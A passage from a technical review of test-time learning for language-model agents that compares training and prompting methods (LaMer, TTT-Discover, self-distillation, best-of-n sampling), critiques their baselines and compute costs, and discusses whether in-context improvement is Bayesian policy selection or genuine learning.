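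Single-episode training with GiGPO raised the success rate of one attempt but made further attempts, which were apparently independent, nearly redundant. If every MineSweeper board had a 52% chance of being solved on each attempt, three attempts would solve 89% of boards, but GiGPO solved 55.1%. Jiang and colleagues also found that the original model's attempts were the most varied, followed by LaMer's and then GiGPO's.

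LaMer's lead over GiGPO therefore doesn't show how much the feedback helped, because its attempts would be more varied even without feedback. A fairer baseline would be three independent first attempts by the LaMer model. These would solve 83% of boards if all boards were equally difficult and fewer otherwise, so feedback helped only if they would actually solve less than the 74.4% that LaMer reached.

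Both training methods used the same number of episodes per weight update. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because each episode has to wait for the one before it. The success rates above don't account for any of this training, which matters far more to someone with a single problem than to a user who will run the model on thousands of similar tasks.

The benefits of LaMer training carried over to related tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. Models trained with LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of chores of one kind and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for models given single-episode training.

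LaMer also did better when the prompt contained only the reflections, without the failed episodes. Success within three attempts rose from 74.4% to 80.5% on MineSweeper, and slightly on the other two tasks. Even a model trained to use its earlier attempts may therefore do better without the full text of the failed ones.

Other methods use different objectives. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the final episode, so the model isn't penalized for earlier failures. This suits an agent that has to adapt to an opponent before a match that counts. It is less suitable when a user can keep the best of all the attempts, because training doesn't reward earlier successes. *Meta-TTL* (2026) keeps the agent's parameters fixed and improves the instructions for rewriting its prompt between episodes. It weights the score of episode k by k, so if two sessions have the same average score,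 one that improves is rated higher than one that gets worse.

### One long run or many short ones

An agent on a long task can spend hours on one attempt, and its user has to decide how to divide the time. Let S(t) be the probability that a run has not succeeded after time t. If the user splits a budget T into k independent runs, all of them fail with probability S(T/k)ᵏ, so splitting is better when

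S(T/k)ᵏ < S(T).

Splitting a long run into shorter independent runs makes no difference if a run that has not yet succeeded is equally likely to succeed in every hour. Splitting helps when the chance of success per hour falls during a run, for example because the agent gets stuck on a bad plan, and hurts when that chance rises. For example, if an agent must read the code for half an hour before it can make progress, and then succeeds at a steady rate of 0.2 per hour, one eight-hour run succeeds 78% of the time. Eight one-hour runs succeed only 55% of the time, because they spend half their time reading.

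Average success rates aren't enough to choose between one long run and several short ones, for the same reason that they overstate coverage. Suppose an agent solves 20% of a benchmark in one hour and 50% in eight. Eight independent one-hour runs could solve as little as 20%, if every run solves the same tasks, or as much as 83%, if each run has a 20% chance of solving any given task. Choosing how to divide the time therefore requires repeated runs of each task.

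*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of long time budgets from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It compared agents with human experts on seven machine learning research tasks. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The experts gained more from additional time than the agents of 2024 did, even though the agents could also keep the best of many runs.

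Later agents can use much longer runs. On the packing problem that Liu, Mang and colleagues studied, the best sessions were about 33 million tokens long. In *Continue or Restart?*, with limits of up to 100,000 tokens, restarting rarely helped. Both results would make sense if agents progress steadily early in a run and slow down much later, although the tasks and agents also differed.

Parallel runs can also share information while they are under way. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPEPO*, trained agents to act in up to four copies of a simulated task at once, with all the observations in one prompt. If the agent finds an empty drawer in one copy, it doesn't need to open the same drawer in the others. The training also rewards the agent for not repeating actions within or across copies. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method succeeded on 61.4% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared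 with 47.5% for the strongest method that acts in one copy.

However, the agent solved a task if any one of its four copies succeeded, while the baseline had a single run. If all tasks were equally difficult, two independent runs of the baseline would solve 72% of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that independent runs tend to repeat the same actions, and GiGPO's results support this. They also report that their agent used about as many tokens as strong single-copy agents. The experiment therefore shows that the method is efficient, but not that four copies do better when they share information.

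### Updating the weights during the attempts

A user can train the model on its earlier attempts while it works on the problem, instead of putting them in the prompt. This is not in-context learning, but it shows how much a system can gain from the same attempts when its weights can change.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that trains the open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem for 50 steps. At each step, the model makes 512 attempts. The program scores them, updates a small set of weights added to the model, and stores the solutions. Later attempts start from stored solutions. The selection rule favors solutions that scored well or led to good results, and gives a bonus to those rarely used.

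Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a user with one problem wants the highest. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[exp(βR)],

averaged over starting solutions, where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose one approach always scores 6, while another scores 12 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 6 compared with 1.2. With β = 1, however, the first is worth 6 and the second 9.7, so training favours the risky approach. The program adjusts β during the run, because a high value makes early training unstable.

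Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover's result with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the original model, the same number of attempts that TTT-Discover makes. On some problems, they also ran the evolutionary system OpenEvolve for 25,600 attempts.

| Problem | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
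| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest, million points (higher is better) | 772 | – | 848 |
| Removing noise from data on blood cells (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

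TTT-Discover won every comparison. Its GPU program was faster than the best human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds. On the Erdős problem, independent sampling beat both OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve's published result. But OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many of its responses ran out of space.

Both methods made the same number of attempts, but TTT-Discover also trained on its attempts. By the usual estimate, training a small set of added weights takes about twice as much arithmetic per token as generating the text. With equal arithmetic, independent sampling could have made about 77,000 attempts, three times as many. That would be unlikely to make the best GPU program from independent sampling more than four times as fast, though it might narrow the gap on the Erdős problem.

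TTT-Discover also differs from best-of-n sampling because it reuses solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran variants once each on the GPU problem to separate the effect of reuse from that of training. The times below come from their own evaluator, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Fastest program, microseconds | Every attempt starts from the original program | Attempts start from stored solutions |
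|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training for the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training that favours the highest reward | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone barely improved on best-of-n sampling. Reusing earlier solutions with fixed weights, a form of program search, reduced the time by 61%. Adding training that favoured the highest reward reduced it by another 42%, while training for the average reward gained only 4%. Most of the improvement therefore came without changing the weights, and training helped much only when the model could also build on earlier solutions.

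This helps to explain an apparently contrary result in *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026), which found that independent sampling beat one to five steps of training on GPU programs when each method had 320 attempts. The training aimed at average reward and did not reuse solutions, a combination that achieved almost nothing in TTT-Discover. It also had far fewer attempts than TTT-Discover.

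Barnes's headline comparison, 90% for best-of-64 sampling and 30.6% for training, exaggerates the difference. The 90% is the share of tasks on which at least one of 64 programs was correct and faster than the reference, while the 30.6% is the share of individual programs that were. Independent sampling reached 39.8% of its individual programs, and training results varied widely between runs. On a harder set of tasks, independent sampling reached 36.9% and the model reached 16.3% after one training step. But the model had scored only 17.5% in the training run before any update, so most of that gap can't be an effect of training.

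Barnes attributes the failure to a loss of variety and says that training made the model more confident in its worst programs. But the correlation between a program's improbability under the model and its speed went from −0.20 to −0.28, which means that the trained model gave relatively more probability to faster programs.

### Learning before the first success

With a pass/fail grader, ordinary reinforcement learning can't start until an attempt succeeds, because identical rewards give it nothing to prefer. Test-time self-distillation avoids this by training on error messages. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model makes an attempt y at a task x and receives feedback f, such as the input that caused a crash. The program then calculates how probable the model would find each possible next token in y if it could also see f. Training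 minimises

Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎)),

where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and the program holds the second one fixed. The model thus learns to write without the feedback as it would have written with it, and the error message doesn't have to stay in the prompt.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this method with Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench problems that the model rarely solved, allowing 2,750 attempts per problem. They compared the method with independent sampling from the original model and with a loop that kept the weights fixed and put the feedback in the prompt.

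| Probability of a solution within 2,750 attempts | 9 very hard problems | 19 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with fixed weights | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| Independent sampling | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Test-time self-distillation | 53.2% | 78% |

The loop with fixed weights came last, even though it received error messages as well as a score. A second version, which also kept the failed programs in the prompt, did clearly worse. The better version's prompt filled up after roughly 840 to 1,000 attempts on average, and it then had to discard its oldest feedback.

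Self-distillation did best, but on the very hard problems it led independent sampling by about one problem in nine, and a single problem that only self-distillation solved could account for nearly all of that lead. Hübotter and colleagues also report that self-distillation needed about a third as many attempts as independent sampling to reach a 22% chance of success. That comparison leaves out the computation used for training. If the method updates all the weights, generating an attempt, rereading it with the feedback and training on it take about five times as much arithmetic as just generating an attempt. The increase in time would be smaller, because a computer can process the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel.

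What self-distillation teaches is also in doubt. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same method in ordinary training, where the model has to apply what it learned to other problems. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the training problems by 23.1 percentage points but lowered it on new problems by 2.5 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new problems by 3.7 points. Self-distillation also reduced the number of different programs the model wrote for each training problem.

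When the user has only one problem to solve, failing to generalise doesn't matter, but losing variety could, because a model that settles on a wrong approach before its first success will waste the remaining attempts. Random changes to the weights can also reach solutions that sampling misses. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses such changes to train research agents, but its method needs the correct answer to judge each change.

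## Whether the improvement is a search over policies the model already had

When the weights stay fixed, the same network produces a loop's first answer and its fiftieth. Whether the loop only searches among things the model could already produce depends on what "could already produce" means. The phrase has at least three senses, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

### Possible, findable and latent

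An answer is possible if the model gives it any probability above zero. The sampling formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every finite text that the sampling rules allow is possible in this sense, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. In practice, nobody would ever draw many of these texts. If a model gave each token of a 200-token text a probability of one half, the whole text would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. It is therefore true but uninformative to say that a loop's answer was possible from the start, and it would be just as true of a model after any amount of retraining.

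An answer is findable if the model is likely enough to produce it within the sampling budget, so findability depends on the number of draws as well as on the model. After n failures in a row, an experimenter can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n, which is about 0.3% for 1,024 draws.

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, but their results illustrate the distinction for prompts too. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both versions solved every puzzle, so training had made the model much more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model scored 30% and the original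 40%.

A latent policy is a way of behaving that the model learned in training and that the right prompt can bring out. For example, a model asked for a weather forecast will practically never answer with a sea shanty, however many times the user samples, but it will write one immediately if the prompt asks for the forecast in that form.

Best-of-n sampling tests only whether the model can find an answer from one particular prompt. It would miss the sea shanty, and it can succeed where the model has no relevant skill. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers among them. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model solved all of them within 8,192 attempts per problem, but 100 blind guesses per problem would solve about 97%. The paper proposes counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On a less familiar version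 of the problems, the same model did well when the required share was below 1% and much worse when it was 2.5%.

When a loop beats best-of-n sampling, as it did in the Game of 24, its answers are hard to find by sampling from the original prompt. Even so, the model may already have had a latent policy that produces them.

### The Bayesian account

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise version of the idea that the context selects a latent policy. In its opening example, the prompt says that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, then mentions Marie Curie. GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". On the paper's account, the model has seen many short biographies in training, and the two examples are enough to identify the pattern.

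Xie and colleagues analysed prompts that contain correct examples. To extend the account to scored attempts, let θ stand for a kind of task that occurred in training, x for the original prompt, and D for the attempts y₁, …, yₙ with their rewards r₁, …, rₙ. The model then behaves as if it computed

p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | x, D),

where

p(θ | x, D) ∝ p(θ | x) × p(r₁ | y₁, θ) × … × p(rₙ | yₙ, θ).

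The prediction is an average over all the tasks the model might be facing, weighted by each task's posterior probability, which is its probability given the evidence. A reward raises the posterior probability of the tasks under which that reward was likely.

A few rewards can make a model likely to use a policy it rarely samples. Suppose the model initially gives a 1% probability to the task whose policy works, and each reward is ten times as likely if this task is the right one. The probability rises to 9% after one reward, 50% after two and 91% after three. The loop's fourth attempt would then use the right policy about nine times in ten, compared with one time in a hundred for an independent sample, even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

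In this formula the attempts matter only through their rewards, because an ideal reasoner learns nothing about a task from text it wrote itself. Kwon and colleagues found that missing or random rewards barely changed the improvement, which is hard to reconcile with that ideal. Their finding would make more sense if the model treated its attempts as examples from someone else.

The proof by Xie and colleagues also assumes that the task in the prompt belongs to the family seen in training. If a task starts with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability, so on this strict version the context can only select among tasks in that family.

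In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether real networks have this limit. They trained small transformers to predict the outputs of linear rules with eight hidden coefficients from up to 16 noisy examples, and varied the number of different rules in the training data. Two Bayesian strategies are natural for this task. The first is to consider only the rules from training, which works very well on those rules and badly on new ones. The second is to consider every possible rule, which amounts to ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule to noisy data.

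With up to about 64 rules in training, the transformer behaved like the narrow strategy and couldn't solve new tasks. With many more, its predictions came close to those of ridge regression, the broad strategy, even for rules it had never seen. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Above it, more training data brought the transformer closer to the broad strategy, although the narrow one would have given a lower training error.

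Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the network departs from the prior that its training data imply. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) instead describe both strategies as Bayesian with different priors, and they predict a network's outputs almost perfectly as a weighted average of the two. These accounts differ mostly in terminology, and under both, a network with fixed weights can solve tasks absent from its training data, at least when the new tasks have the same mathematical form as the old ones.

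### The order of evidence and the martingale property

An experimenter can check some consequences of exact Bayesian reasoning without looking inside the network. If each reward depends only on the action and the task, the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the conclusion. For example, pressing button A and then button B should support the same conclusion as pressing B and then A, as long as each button gives the same reward in both orders.

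The martingale property is less obvious. A forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. Likewise, if a model gives button A a 70% chance of being the best, and then simulates future presses and payouts from its own predictions, its probability for A should still average 70% over many simulations. In symbols,

E[π(a | Dₙ₊ₘ) | Dₙ] = π(a | Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the history after n presses and the model generates the next m presses itself.

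In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of both properties on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and two variants, all trained on bandit problems. To test for order, they sorted each history from lowest reward to highest. In another test, they replaced the individual rewards but kept each button's average, which should also make no difference to an ideal Bayesian with the right model of the noise. They compared the networks' action probabilities before and after these changes in 5,000 problems per test and found a systematic difference in every test.

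They also tried a version of the network that ignores order by construction. It passed the sorting test automatically but still failed when they replaced the rewards, and it failed the martingale test, so sensitivity to order was not the only problem.

The martingale test needs predicted rewards, and the original network predicts only actions. One variant predicts the best button and that button's reward. But a button gives a higher average reward in problems where it is the best one, so the simulated rewards are too high and would usually make even an ideal Bayesian's predictions drift. The other variant predicts the next press and its reward, which makes the test fair. It failed in 78 of 80 settings, and the p-values in the other two were just under 0.1.

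This variant's decisions were nevertheless about as good as those of Thompson sampling on one of the three kinds of bandit. Thompson sampling, the standard Bayesian method for these problems, draws one possible task from the posterior and takes the best action for that task. The close match is not very surprising, because Chen and colleagues had trained this variant on records of Thompson sampling. Still, the result shows that a network can make good decisions without exactly the right probabilities.

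A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the many p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ don't necessarily mean the networks failed badly. With 5,000 histories, an average shift of one percentage point would give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁴ if individual shifts varied by about five points. A perfectly sorted history of 50 presses would also almost never occur in training, so the networks might be close to Bayesian on ordinary histories and go wrong on strange ones.

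These results don't transfer directly to large language models, because the networks had four layers containing roughly 50,000 weights and had learned only bandits. But language models have failed similar tests. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on simple artificial data. The martingale property mostly held over short continuations, but the models' predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, and warn against using such a model to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial, since its predictions could depend on which patient it fills in first.

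Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian prediction fails, but measure how many more bits a model needs than an ideal Bayesian to encode the next observation. After 256 coin-flip results, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits per prediction and the 14B version needed 0.011, when a fair coin flip contains one bit. They mixed in 1% random guessing to rule out infinite penalties. By this measure, the models are very nearly Bayesian on simple data.

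This evidence doesn't settle whether a model is selecting a policy it already had or learning a new one. A model could fail every Bayesian test and still be selecting among old policies, in a sloppy, order-dependent way. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained came close to an ideal Bayesian with a broad prior, and they solved new tasks. The range of tasks the prior covers matters more here than the accuracy of the probabilities. Predicting the next coin flip is also a much simpler problem than writing a better essay after seeing the scores of ten others.

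### Writing the abstracts of unseen papers

Song and colleagues designed an experiment to separate learning from search. They took 30 research papers that appeared after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended, gave the model only each paper's title, and had it write the abstract. Both the reward and the final measure were ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's words that also appear in the model's version.

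| Method | Share of the real abstract recovered |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 independent draws | 0.44 |
| Self-Refine | 0.45 |
| Reflexion | 0.46 |
| Loop after 200 scored attempts | 0.59 |

For a real abstract of 150 words, the loop's lead over best-of-n sampling is about 22 words. Song and colleagues argue that the model must have learned from the rewards, because it had never seen the abstracts and so couldn't have found these words by searching its memory.

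The gap is too large for a few more draws to close. The budgets were unequal: 200 attempts with a full history cost as much as about 4,200 fresh draws, if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one and there is no caching. But best-of-n sampling improves very slowly at this point. If the scores of fresh drafts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, going from 1,024 draws to 4,200 would raise the best score by only about 0.01. A score of 0.59 would be about eight standard deviations above the average draft, so sampling from the title alone would not find abstracts this good.

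Self-Refine is a partial control because it does not receive the reward. It levelled off after a few rounds, so repeated rewriting was not enough. Reflexion had access to the reward but did little better, which suggests that having the score somewhere in the process was not enough either.

One objection is that the score leaks information about the hidden abstract. If adding a technical term to a draft raises the recall, the term is in the abstract. With 150 possible levels, 199 scores could carry up to about 1,400 bits, which is more than enough to pick out 22 extra words from a list of 2,000 plausible ones, since that takes at most about 250 bits.

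This limits how far the result generalises, because few real graders compare an answer word by word with a hidden solution. It isn't evidence against learning as such, since every useful reward gives some information about which answers the grader scores highly.

The leak also makes the task easy for plain hill climbing, as in the ten-bit puzzle. A script could add a few candidate terms at a time and keep those that raise the score. The loop may have used a better method, but the experiment doesn't compare it with such a script.

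The most serious objection is that recall favours longer texts. A 600-word draft will usually score higher than a 150-word one, and the model could have noticed this and written more. That would be learning from reward, but the model would have learned only one fact about the grader. Independent samples might have improved as much if the prompt had asked for 600 words. Even without scores, a model with 199 drafts in its prompt could combine their vocabulary in one long text.

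Song and colleagues report versions of their method with zero or missing rewards only for the three main benchmarks. For this test, the missing controls include a loop without rewards, a loop with the rewards shuffled among the drafts, a fixed length for all methods, and independent draws with an instruction to write long, term-rich abstracts.

Changing the target would be more informative. The prompt contains only the title, so an experimenter could write two plausible abstracts for the same title and run the loop once against each. If each final draft resembles its own target more than the other, the difference must come from the rewards, because the weights, title and instructions were the same. Greater length or a larger vocabulary would not produce that pattern.

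The experimenter could also base the reward on only half of the real abstract's sentences and measure recall on the other half, which would show what kind of information the model had picked up. If the model had collected words one by one, recall would improve mainly on the rewarded half. If it had worked out what the paper was about, recall should improve on the other half as well.

### Selection, learning and computation

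The best argument for selection is that a frozen network is a fixed function from prompts to probabilities, so training already determined how it would respond to every possible history of attempts and scores. If three rewards can raise a policy's probability from 1% to 91%, large improvements don't require a new policy. The small effect of false rewards also suggests that models often follow their existing preferences. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the method is limited by what the model learned in training, though they tested no model with more than 100 billion parameters.

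Some improvements, however, depend on facts that were in neither the weights nor the original prompt. Examples are the secret string in the ten-bit puzzle and the arbitrary number that Monea and colleagues assigned to each category of bank question. Llama partly learned these numbers and applied them to new questions. Because the numbers were arbitrary, the model could not have learned in training which one belonged to which category. Song and colleagues also point to Laskin and colleagues' transformer, which improved at bandit problems where the best options were the opposite of those in training, so it can't have been repeating memorised answers.

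The two arguments are compatible, because the policy that the context selects can itself be a way of learning. In one task from Wurgaft and colleagues' study, a network is shown balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. The memorising strategy compares the draws with the urns from training. The generalising strategy counts the colours and adds one to each count, so after seven red balls and three blue ones it gives red a probability of 8/12, or 67%. The network acquired this counting rule in training, and the context may have selected it, but the network still learns about this urn by applying the rule to the draws.

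Researchers still dispute how much information the context has to supply. If the model can only choose among 64 remembered tasks, the context can provide at most six bits about which task it faces. If the model can fit any linear rule, each further example makes its estimate of the rule more precise. Learning to write longer abstracts takes perhaps one or two bits of feedback, while recovering the particular terms in a hidden abstract takes many more.

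Many benchmark tasks require no outside information. In the Game of 24, the four numbers and the rules determine which answers are correct. GPT-4.1 also graded its own steps, so the scores came from the same weights as the attempts. The loop's 90% therefore can't reflect the discovery of a hidden fact. The scores could have helped the model select a better approach, or they could have worked as notes in a long calculation, recording which first steps fail. In the second case, the model would be working out an answer, rather than selecting a policy it already had or learning about the world.

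The same applies to a programming exercise if its description is complete, but not if hidden tests settle an ambiguity in it. In ScienceWorld, an object's location is unknown, but the simulator's replies reveal it as well as the rewards do.

The distinction affects whether a short instruction can replace the loop. If the loop only selects a general policy, an instruction can describe that policy for all later tasks, and independent draws with that instruction should match the loop without the long history. If the gain depends on facts the loop has found about a particular target, an instruction without those facts won't reproduce it, and the next target will need its own feedback.
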